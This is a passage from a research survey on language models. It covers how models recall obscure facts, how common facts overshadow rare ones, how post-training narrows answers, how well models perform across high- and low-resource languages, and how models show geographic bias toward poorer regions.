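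DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, is the best performer and the most interesting exception. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, which Smith and colleagues present as evidence that larger models still do poorly on little-studied topics. But across all 24 topics, the rank correlation between its scores and the size of the literature was only 0.02, against a median of 0.55 for the 38 models. Smith and colleagues attribute the low correlation to a ceiling effect, since most of the model's references were correct whatever the topic. The same result would also be expected if exposure had largely stopped limiting recall at this level of difficulty, though the gap between topics might return on a harder test.

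*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* suggests that model size will continue to matter for recalling obscure facts. Its author, Bojie Li, put 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity to open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly on tests of reasoning. Li argues that developers can find more compact ways to encode a skill, but not an arbitrary fact such as the founding year of an obscure university. If so, small models will continue to miss many obscure facts unless they can look them up. However, the test probably exaggerates the effect of size, because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right.

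Storage is only part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues, who found that small models overwrite what they learn from rare examples, also varied how far apart those examples were. They added an artificial task to OLMo's training text, either as one example in every batch or in larger groups at longer intervals, up to 100 examples every 100 batches. The total number of examples was the same, but models learned the task less well when the gaps were longer. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often disturbed the neurons that handled the task, while in one with a billion, those updates hardly affected the task.

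### When a common fact displaces a rare one

A model can also get a fact wrong because a better-known one resembles it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this knowledge overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. When they asked a Qwen model to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The association between machine learning and Bengio apparently outweighed the word "African".

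Overshadowing depends on how common a fact is compared with similar facts, so it can affect facts that are not rare in absolute terms. A model might have stored facts about the Joola and still describe the Titanic when a user asks about a passenger ship that sank with well over a thousand people aboard.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by training models on artificial statements. Two sets of statements shared most of their words but had different endings, and one set was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The measure was

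*R* = (probability of the common ending after a rare prompt) / (probability of the common ending after a common prompt)

An *R* of 0 means the model never makes the substitution, and an *R* of 1 means it ignores the words that distinguish the two prompts. *R* rose in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between the sets, so going from 2:1 to 20:1 raised *R* as much as going from 5:1 to 50:1. It also rose when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt. For example, GPT-4o answered correctly that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive, but when the dead cat was one detail in a longer description of the thought experiment, the model gave the textbook answer of 50 per cent.

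*R* rose with model size. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern in five models trained further on unbalanced sets of statements. These results seem to contradict the finding that larger models protect rare material better.

The two kinds of experiment test different abilities, though. Huang and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a rare task that looked nothing like the surrounding text. The overshadowing experiments tested whether a few unusual words in an otherwise familiar prompt would change a model's answer. A larger model may learn the familiar pattern more firmly and so apply it more readily where it doesn't belong. But the largest models in these experiments had only 13 billion parameters, and the main training text was artificial. The examples from commercial models are single answers, chosen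 because they were wrong. Overshadowing occurs, but there is little evidence that it gets worse with size in today's strongest models.

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* cites a study in which open models missed about 60 per cent of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt contained the relevant symptoms. The models may have favoured common diagnoses over rare ones, or they may have learned too little about the rare diseases.

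### Why larger models can know more and still rank by exposure

Larger models recall more of what people rarely mention, yet the larger OLMo model's popularity rankings followed exposure more closely. Both can be true because low exposure makes the right answer harder to recall, while in a test of popularity, exposure is close to being the right answer. A better model should therefore match exposure more closely when ranking popularity.

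Learning more about obscure names may even have caused the closer match. A model that has learned little about a name can mistake its owner for someone famous. If a model separated the famous and obscure groups perfectly, its overall correlation would be 0.75 plus a quarter of the average correlation within the groups. That average rose from about 0.37 in the smaller model to 0.41 in the larger, which would add only 0.01 to the overall correlation. The overall correlation actually rose by 0.06, so most of the increase probably came from mistaking fewer obscure people for famous ones.

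Questions about something other than popularity are a fairer test of inheritance. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but OLMo's training text mentions France about three times as often. For versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in training, they estimated how well three things predicted the model's choice: which name appeared more often in the training text, which came first in the prompt, and which had the higher true value. This is close to the equation in the first section, with true values as magnitude and mentions as exposure.

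Early in training, models tended to pick the name that appeared more often in the training text. In the first saved version of the 32-billion-parameter model, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's choice in 15 of 18 variants of the test, including eight of the nine where the task was to pick the smaller value and the more frequent name is usually wrong. Later, models tended to pick a name by its position in the prompt. When comparing countries by area, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never got past this stage. The 13-billion-parameter model began to answer by true area after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter one after about 400 billion.

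To test the cause, Chan and colleagues also trained small models. The early preference for familiar names was much weaker when the training text mentioned all countries about equally often. The models learned to answer by true value only when the text included enough sentences that compared countries correctly. Even then, they were more accurate when the right answer was the more familiar name. Uneven exposure therefore causes a bias toward the familiar, at least in small models, and enough relevant training can reduce it without removing it.

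Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, found the same remnant in finished models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models for ten kinds of comparison, such as the lengths of rivers and the heights of buildings, and separately asked for the figures. They balanced the test so that the more popular name, measured by page views, was right exactly half the time. Models of every size were roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the right answer was the more popular name.

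The models' comparisons often contradicted the figures they gave. A model could give the correct lengths of two rivers and still name the shorter one as the longer. The 32-billion-parameter models relied on their figures more when those figures were accurate, and otherwise tended to use cues such as popularity and the order of the names. The smallest models showed no such difference. When Lehmann and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before answering, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, but some contradictions remained.

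Larger models can learn to use the facts when they answer comparisons that people have often written about, such as the areas of countries. They may be less able to do this for neglected subjects, because their figures are likely to be poor and their training text may contain few comparisons to learn from. Under those conditions, even the larger models in these studies relied on familiarity.

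## Experiments on which training stage narrows a model's answers

Language models often give nearly the same answer to a question that has many good ones. Experiments so far suggest that both human text and post-training contribute to this convergence. Base models already favour certain stock answers, and post-training usually makes them give those answers far more often. Developers would need different text to reduce the part that comes from human text, but they could address the part that comes from post-training by changing the example answers or the way they reward the model.

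### How similar the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of convergence. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for a motto or a short story. They had more than 70 models answer 100 of these requests, 50 times per request, at a temperature of 1.

To compare the answers, they used embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. For two such lists, *a* and *b*, the measure was

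cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The similarity score is 1 when the lists of numbers representing two texts point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues also describe a smaller group of answers built around a weaver.

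The original study compared a similarity of 0.8 only with the scores for answers to different requests, which were 0.1 to 0.2. But any two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above roughly 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the answers into ideas. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so some convergence remains.

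Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the metaphors for time. In the original answers they could obtain, from 43 models, 90 per cent mentioned a river, 3 per cent mentioned weaving, and many other ideas appeared rarely. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that faithfully copied human writing would also do so often. Neither study had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI.

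### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the base version of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, with the version its developer had post-trained to follow instructions. Liu asked both versions 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions, ten times each and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of letters. The base model's ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 groups on average, compared with 3.58 for the tuned model. All ten answers fell into one group on 1 per cent of questions for the base model and 28.5 per cent for the tuned model.

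The difference must come from post-training. But the questions have correct answers, so it is fine for a model to always explain that swallowed watermelon seeds are harmless. The grouping also depends on the answers' wording and length. Liu had cut answers off at 40 tokens. In a check on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 increased the tuned model's average from 3.02 groups to 8.30, although 8 per cent of questions still produced a single group, compared with almost none for the base model. The reported gap therefore overstates how much the tuned model's ideas had narrowed.

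### Adding metaphors to the training examples

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn convergence before post-training begins. They studied two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, whose post-training has three stages: training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and training with verifiable rewards. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, the average similarity of the smaller OLMo 3 model's answers was already 0.79 after the first stage and rose only to 0.83 by the last.

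The smaller Tulu model fits their argument less well. Its average similarity was 0.71 after the first stage, which is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, and rose to 0.80 after preference training. This comparison also left out the base models, so it can't show whether the convergence began in the first stage or was already present before it.

Fortier and colleagues tested that directly by training a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors dealt with the five topics they planned to test. The trained model still had a favourite comparison for most of those topics, such as a river for time and a shadow for doubt. They then retrained it with one extra example for each topic:

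- When the example used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of its answers.
- When it used the model's sixth most common comparison, the share was only 1 to 12 per cent.
- When it used an implausible food, such as time as a sandwich, the model never repeated it.

The model learned the sandwich metaphor only when its training examples included five to seven copies. Fortier and colleagues conclude that example answers can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That conclusion is too strong, because seven copies were enough to introduce the metaphor and made up less than 1 per cent of the training examples. The experiment does show that teaching a model to favour a new answer takes more training than reinforcing one it already favours.

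The most direct evidence comes from base models with no further training. When the prompt was only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the completions were varied. When "Sure! Happy to help." came first, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87 per cent of completions, and OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85 per cent. The base models already had these preferences, but showed them only when the prompt resembled a chatbot's reply. The preferences may not come entirely from human writing, since the pretraining text of recent models can include chatbot answers.

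### How far the two experiments conflict

The results are mostly compatible. Liu found that a base model's answers vary, and Fortier and colleagues found the same with a plain prompt. Post-training could turn a preference that appears only in some contexts into the default.

Researchers disagree about which stage narrows answers most. Liu blames preference training, citing results from Zephyr, a tuned version of the open model Mistral 7B. The share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group rose from 0 to 1.5 per cent after the first stage and to 4 per cent after preference training. But the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 to 8.01. Liu found almost no narrowing at any stage in a Tulu 3 model, whereas Fortier and colleagues found that answers became clearly more similar in a closely related model. This may be because Liu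 measured similarity in wording, while Fortier and colleagues measured similarity in meaning.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured both across 15 tasks, using versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters. Variety of vocabulary held steady or increased while variety of meaning fell. The table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning was left after each stage:

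| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

In its first stage, Think learned from reasoning examples written by just two AI models and lost most of its variety. Instruct continued from that stage, trained on examples from a wider range of sources, and regained some variety, but lost it again in preference training. Which stage reduces variety most therefore seems to depend on the training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that training on example answers can narrow or widen a model's output.

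RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, but its stories were judged no better than the base model's, while the other two versions won over 97 per cent of comparisons with it. Some of the variety that post-training removes consists of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the loss of variety remained on one coding test and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions.

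Additional training alone does not seem to narrow a model's answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose between options with stated probabilities and measured how far the choices departed from those probabilities, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. A Qwen2.5 base model scored 0.20 and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.54. Another version, trained on trillions more tokens of mostly code but not instruction-tuned, scored 0.17. When they applied only part of the change that instruction tuning had made to the weights, the error rose only part of the way.

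### Why raters may favour the familiar

Human raters may prefer answers that sound familiar, which would make preference training narrow a model's output even if raters are careful and the training works perfectly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the reward for an answer *y* as

*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + α × ln *p*(*y*)

Here *u* is the answer's real quality, *p* is its probability in the base model, which stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Preference training looks for a model with a high average reward, minus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. The best solution gives each answer a probability *q* proportional to

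*p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β)

Substituting the reward turns this into

*p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*u*(*y*) / β)

If two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both and cancels out. This leaves the base model's probability, raised to a power above 1 whenever α is positive, which favours the more common answer.

Suppose a base model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and α is twice β, so the power is 3. The cubes are 0.216 and 0.064, and rescaling them to add up to one gives about 77 and 23 per cent. A split of 90 to 10 becomes 99.9 to 0.1. Cubing the probabilities has the same effect as setting the temperature to one third, except that the change is now in the model's weights.

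*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias with 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to score the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability as more helpful, with an α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. This supports the direction of the effect, though the more probable answers may also have been clearer or better written. The estimate used probability per token, so it does not give the power for a whole answer.

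Typicality bias can't directly explain narrowing that happens before preference training. Jang and colleagues found that a Mistral model tuned on example answers, apparently without human ratings, also did worse than its base version. The bias could still reach a model indirectly if other tuned models wrote its example answers.

The formula allows a rare answer to win if raters recognise that it is better, but they may not when the subject is neglected. A rater who has never heard of the Joola may rate an answer that mentions it the same as a more familiar answer, in which case the familiar one wins.

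The probabilities can be too lopsided for a higher temperature to reverse the sharpening in practice, though it would in theory. For some targets, Jang and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 17 to restore a 70–30 split, but the maximum allowed is 2. The model still has knowledge of the range of human answers. When they asked it to estimate how survey answers were distributed, its error was less than half the error from having it answer repeatedly as different people.

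### Agreement among 105 models

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for one-word answers and counted exact matches, which avoided the problems of measuring similarity. The October version covers 105 models, up from 44 when the project began in July 2026, and uses 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", each asked up to eight times. Oak made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of responses.

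Unlike the earlier studies, this one compares models with people. For 20 categories, Parikh took the first example each person gave in an existing survey that had asked for lists of examples. The most common answer accounted for 36 per cent of people's first responses and 69 per cent of the models' answers. Only 31 per cent of people listed oak first. The people were American undergraduates from around 2004, and listing examples is a slightly different task from the models', but the gap is large, so models seem to exaggerate human favourites, at least in simple categories like these.

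Parikh also tested open models at each stage. For a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the share of answers that matched the most common answer across the 105 models rose from 23 per cent in the base model to 54 per cent after training on examples, and changed little afterwards. Some of that rise came from the model learning to answer questions, so Parikh also compared the probabilities that base models gave to the leading answers in each category. The base models already ranked the 105 models' most common answer first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance. In the OLMo model, training on examples left this figure at 68 per cent but raised that answer's share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58, as the idea of sharpening predicts.

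"Serendipity" is an exception. The OLMo base model never chose it in 199 tries, but after training on examples it became the top answer, at 14 per cent, even though it appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples. Later training can also reverse convergence. DeepSeek V3.2 came from the same base model as an earlier V3 release, but its answers were on average only about a third as likely as that release's to match other models' answers.

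### What stock answers say about neglected ideas

Models can converge on an answer without neglecting anything, as they would if they all named the deadliest disease. Nobody is worse off because models name oaks and not alders, and no outside measure shows that another metaphor for time would be better.

Models also do not simply repeat what is most common in text. Fortier and colleagues report from a preliminary analysis that frequency in the training text alone could not predict a model's favourite metaphor. In Parikh's census, the models' top answer was the most common word in text, out of all the answers they gave, in only 14 of 96 categories. If the models had answered in proportion to word frequency, the top answers would have had an average share of 12 per cent, but they had 63 per cent. These counts are crude because they ignore context. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot",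 but people may be more likely to write "carrot" as an example of a vegetable. The favourites could still come from patterns in human text other than how often each word appears.

The experiments do show how an answer can nearly disappear even though every model has learned it. Fourteen per cent of people named orange as their first fruit, but models gave it in 3 of 828 answers. Asking several models would not help much, since models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. For example, mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup. Asking for something unusual led to a different set of common answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 78 per cent of the answers were durian or rambutan.

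Answers to questions about the world's problems may narrow in the same way. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on prompts about contested values, answers from the Think version of OLMo had 78 per cent less variety of meaning than the base model's. Reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Parikh found that it made one-word answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models where it could be switched off, although its effect on scientific hypotheses may be different. None of these tests compared subjects by magnitude, so they cannot show whether the answers that disappear are the important ones.

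## Tests of how well models work across languages

Language models work worst in the languages with the least text online, but the gap has narrowed quickly in the strongest models. In the broadest recent translation test, the best models of mid-2026 handled Khmer nearly as well as Arabic, while most models still did badly in Fijian and Quechua. How well a model handles a language doesn't determine what it brings up in that language. The language of a question also changes whom models credit with an invention.

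### How unevenly languages appear online

In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, Daniel Gerszon Mahler plots each language's number of speakers against its number of URLs. English accounts for nearly half of all URLs. Languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have few URLs relative to their number of speakers, even when they have hundreds of millions. Mahler concludes that AI is often too inaccurate to be useful in poorer places, but the chart only measures the amount of text in each language and doesn't compare countries or test a model.

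Poorer countries also use AI far less. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones in May 2025. Language probably explains only a small part of this gap. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for socioeconomic and demographic differences and finds that countries with low-resource languages (those with little digital text relative to their number of speakers) had a share of AI users about 20 per cent lower than otherwise expected.

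### Scores by language

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether models perform better in languages with more text. The researchers had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back again. Three models from different developers then compared the resulting English with the original and rated how much of the meaning had survived, from 1 to 5. This didn't require any skill in the other language. The researchers rescaled the average rating to run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that no meaning was lost. On a sample of 300 translations, the judges' average ratings correlated with those of professional linguists at 0.78.

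Burkert and colleagues estimated models' exposure to each language from its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive has roughly 400,000 English pages for every page in Fijian. The correlation between average scores and the logarithm of a language's share was 0.86. German, with 6 per cent of pages, scored 0.88, and Fijian, with 0.0001 per cent, scored 0.29.

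These shares don't follow the number of speakers. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers and Icelandic 370,000, yet Icelandic has nearly four times as many pages. Tagalog is neglected relative to its number of speakers.

The average score also hides large differences between models. The table gives results for three models from 2026, with GPT-5.5 set to reason at length. The last row is calculated from the published averages.

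| Language | Share of pages | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.98% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Indonesian | 1.10% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Basque | 0.049% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Icelandic | 0.038% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Khmer | 0.009% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Ten low-resource languages | up to 0.013% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.27 |

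For GPT-5.5, text share matters much less than the overall correlation suggests. Across the 19 high- and mid-resource languages, the correlation between its scores and the logarithm of text share is only about 0.37. Excluding the languages with the least text would weaken any such correlation, but a small share need not mean a poor score, as with Khmer and Icelandic. The newest models in the test date from June 2026, so later ones may do better.

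Some of the remaining differences may come from the languages themselves. GPT-5.5's three lowest scores among those 19 were for Basque, Indonesian and Finnish, which all use one pronoun for "he" and "she". A translation from English into one of them can therefore lose information about a person's gender. Fijian, Quechua and Guarani, the three languages with the lowest average scores, also use one pronoun for both, so lack of text may not fully explain their results.

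The best-known African benchmark is AfroBench, which covers 64 languages and 15 tasks, according to *AfriqueLLM* (2026). Most published results by language come from older models, but they show how much African languages differ. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model tested did better in English than it did on average across 14 African languages. But Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translating into African languages was much harder, because the model has to write the language as well as understand it.

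Burkert and colleagues also tested whether models could spot grammatical errors. They used sentences that linguists had written and that several models had misjudged as correct or incorrect. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36 and the median model about 0. Models scored 0.68 to 0.94 on errors that the linguists had not selected for difficulty. Many of the hard sentences contained mistakes that native speakers often make. The researchers suggest that models accept these mistakes because they are common in training text. If so, the models are following how people write rather than the official standard.

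### Why the amount of text matters

A model has few chances to learn the words and grammar of a language with little text, and if the model is small, training on English may also overwrite what it has learned. Developers can partly offset this by making such languages a larger share of the training data than they are of the web.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, add another disadvantage. Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that appears most often in sample text. Common English words soon become single tokens, while Amharic words often stay in many pieces because their letter combinations were rare in the sample.

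In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) counted 1.22 tokens per English word with OpenAI's GPT-5 tokenizer. On the same sentences, *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer, which has the same vocabulary as GPT-5's, uses 1.57 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English. At those rates, a 20-word English sentence takes about 24 tokens and its Hindi translation about 38.

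Amharic takes 8.97 tokens per word, over seven times the English figure. Somide treats this ratio as the number of times more tokens the same content needs in Amharic, which probably overstates the difference, because one Amharic word can express what takes several words in English. The extra tokens still matter because companies charge by the token, longer output takes more time, and a model can process only so many tokens at once. By Somide's estimate, a model that can hold 128,000 tokens has room for about 105,000 English words but only 14,000 Amharic ones.

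Tokenization doesn't seem to explain much of the gap in accuracy. Across 15 African languages, Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between the number of tokens needed to encode a language's text and GPT-4o's scores on three AfroBench tasks. Amharic took the most tokens and had an average score of 59 per cent, while Wolof was among the languages that took fewer and averaged 37 per cent. Somide attributes the difference to the amount of training text, but did not measure that amount.

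Tokenizers are also relatively easy to improve. Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer uses only 3.04 tokens per Amharic word. The largest version of the tokenizer in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* can encode Hindi with 3 per cent more tokens than GPT-4o's tokenizer uses for English.

Transfer between languages helps those with little training text. A model uses the same weights for every language, so it can learn how percentages work from English text and apply this in Swahili. Translations and bilingual pages help it associate Swahili words with the English words used in the same contexts. It still has to learn Swahili vocabulary and grammar. It should need fewer examples of a language related to one it has already learned, because the two share more words and grammar.

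The translation scores are consistent with this account but don't prove it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.92 in Icelandic, which is related to English and German, and 0.81 in Tamil, which is unrelated to them and has slightly more pages than Icelandic. But it scored 0.86 in Khmer, which is also unrelated and has fewer pages than either. Maltese averaged 0.74 across all models with only 0.003 per cent of pages. Burkert and colleagues attribute this partly to the translated texts and institutional support that an official EU language receives. With a fairly small amount of well-chosen text, models may therefore perform better in a language than its share of the web suggests.

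### Whether newer models close the gap

The translation gap between high- and low-resource languages is closing, mainly because scores for low-resource languages are rising. Across the models in M-GATE, released from May 2024 to June 2026, the trend line rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages.

Progress at OpenAI was faster. These averages also follow from the published scores:

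| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

About a third of the improvement in low-resource languages came from reasoning, which adds no training text. GPT-5.5 had therefore learned more of these languages than its direct answers showed. Calderon and colleagues found much the same with obscure facts.

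Not every developer's models have improved this much. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra nearly matched GPT-5.5 in German but scored 0.27 in Khmer. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) shows a similar spread in a test that passes text through sequences of languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 out of 100 on high-resource sequences and 79.4 on low-resource ones, where the next-best model scored 64.4.

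The gap is also harder to close when models have to carry out tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) tested seven AI agents in ten languages besides English. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts worked, and success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 points lower than in English. Larger models did not have smaller gaps. Performance fell more in coordinating tools than in quantitative reasoning, as one would expect if reasoning transfers well between languages.

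This doesn't contradict the translation results, because they compare older models with newer ones, not smaller with larger. Long tasks may also magnify small weaknesses. If switching languages lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99 to 98 per cent, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error falls from 82 to 67 per cent.

### How the language changes the answer

Guey and colleagues audited disputed inventions to test what models mention, not how well they write. In June 2026, they asked each of the eleven models 1,380 fixed questions, five times each. Half of the question types were open, such as "Who invented the radio?", and the others named two candidates. Two AI models recorded which claimants each answer mentioned and agreed on 98 per cent of these decisions.

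The table shows how often answers named a person in the language linked to that person's claim, and in the other eleven languages.

| Claimant | Linked language | In that language | In the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Reis (telephone) | German | 65% | 51% |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | 71% | 59% |
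| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% |

Guey and colleagues found that asking in the language linked to a claimant raised the odds of a mention by 80 per cent, after adjusting for answer length, the claimant's prominence and other factors. A claimant who would otherwise appear in half of the answers would appear in about 64 per cent. They used questions about magnetic resonance imaging, whose main claimants are all linked to English, as a control and found little or no effect of language.

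Only 4.6 per cent of the models' answers presented one person as the undisputed inventor, but for insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting is better known than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu, the figure was 23.6 per cent. Models gave such answers 11.2 per cent of the time when the question was open and 3.1 per cent when it named two candidates. Users who already know of a rival can therefore get a fuller answer by naming that person.

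The effect of language could arise because Russian text mentions Popov more often, though the audit doesn't establish this. Guey and colleagues used the length of a person's Wikipedia article in each language to measure exposure. Adjusting for it barely changed the effect, lowering the odds ratio from 1.59 to 1.50. Exposure could still be the cause, because one article is a poor substitute for all the text in a language.

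The results also don't show what happens in low-resource languages. Nine of the twelve languages were European, and none was African. A model could write fluent Swahili and still bring up what is prominent in English text, because it can transfer content from English as well as language skills. Guey and colleagues cite earlier research in which models defaulted to Western reference points even in other languages. If models mention local figures because they trained on local text, they will do so less in languages with little text. A model asked in Wolof, the most widely spoken language in Senegal, about disasters at sea might then still mention the Titanic before the Joola.

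### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests start from English. Every sentence in M-GATE's translation test was originally English, so a high score in Nepali shows that a model can translate English into Nepali and back, but not that it knows much about Nepal. Translation can also introduce faults into the questions. Costa-jussà, who used machine translation with some human checks, found that translation had affected at least 6.4 per cent of the combinations of task and language, though the models accounted for most of the gap.

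Contamination can raise scores. Public test questions can end up in training text, and a model may then score well by remembering them. Burkert and colleagues keep their questions private, but they have to send them to a company to test its model, and some companies don't offer terms that rule out training on them.

Languages with no tests are likely to be among the worst served. Africa has an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 languages, so AfroBench covers 4 per cent of them at most. AfroBench has no results for N'Ko, which needed more tokens per word than any other language Somide measured. M-GATE includes only languages with a widely accepted written standard, which excludes Kurdish because it has two competing standards and two scripts. Average scores therefore probably overstate how well models work across the world's languages.

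## Audits of how models treat poorer regions and marginalized groups

Language models make more mistakes about poorer countries than about rich ones, and when researchers make them compare places, they often rate the poorer ones lower. The low ratings seem easier to change than the factual mistakes. When they have to share out something scarce, some large models now favour people from poorer countries, but recent tests of factual recall still show gaps between regions. Most of these audits use English prompts, so differences between languages explain little of their results.

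### Errors of fact and unfavourable ratings

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models on eleven World Bank statistics about each country, such as population and carbon dioxide emissions. A workshop version of the paper reports error rates 1.5 times higher for sub-Saharan African countries than for North American ones. Some of that gap may come from the statistics themselves, since figures for poor countries are often uncertain and a model may have learned a different estimate.

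In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of places across the world and asked for scores from 0.0 to 9.9 on facts about each place and qualities of its residents. The models did well on facts. GPT-4 Turbo's scores for infant mortality, for example, had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the real rates. But when the researchers asked how moral, intelligent, attractive, likable or hard-working the residents were, most models gave higher scores to places where more infants survive. For Gemini Pro's ratings of intelligence, the correlation with infant survival was 0.67. The models hardly agreed on control topics that don't depend on place, such as residents' body temperature.

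Models usually make factual errors about a place because they have learned too little about it. But a model that rates the residents of poor districts unfavourably may have learned a good deal, since it must be able to tell which districts are poor. More knowledge alone won't correct those ratings.

To compare models, Manvi and colleagues used the score

bias = ρ × MAD × *a*²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and *a* is the share of prompts that the model answered. If ρ is 0.6, MAD is 0.5 and the model answers every prompt, the score is 0.3. If it answers only half of them, the score falls to 0.075. The average score across the five traits ranged from 0.09 for Llama 2 70B to 0.54 for Gemini Pro.

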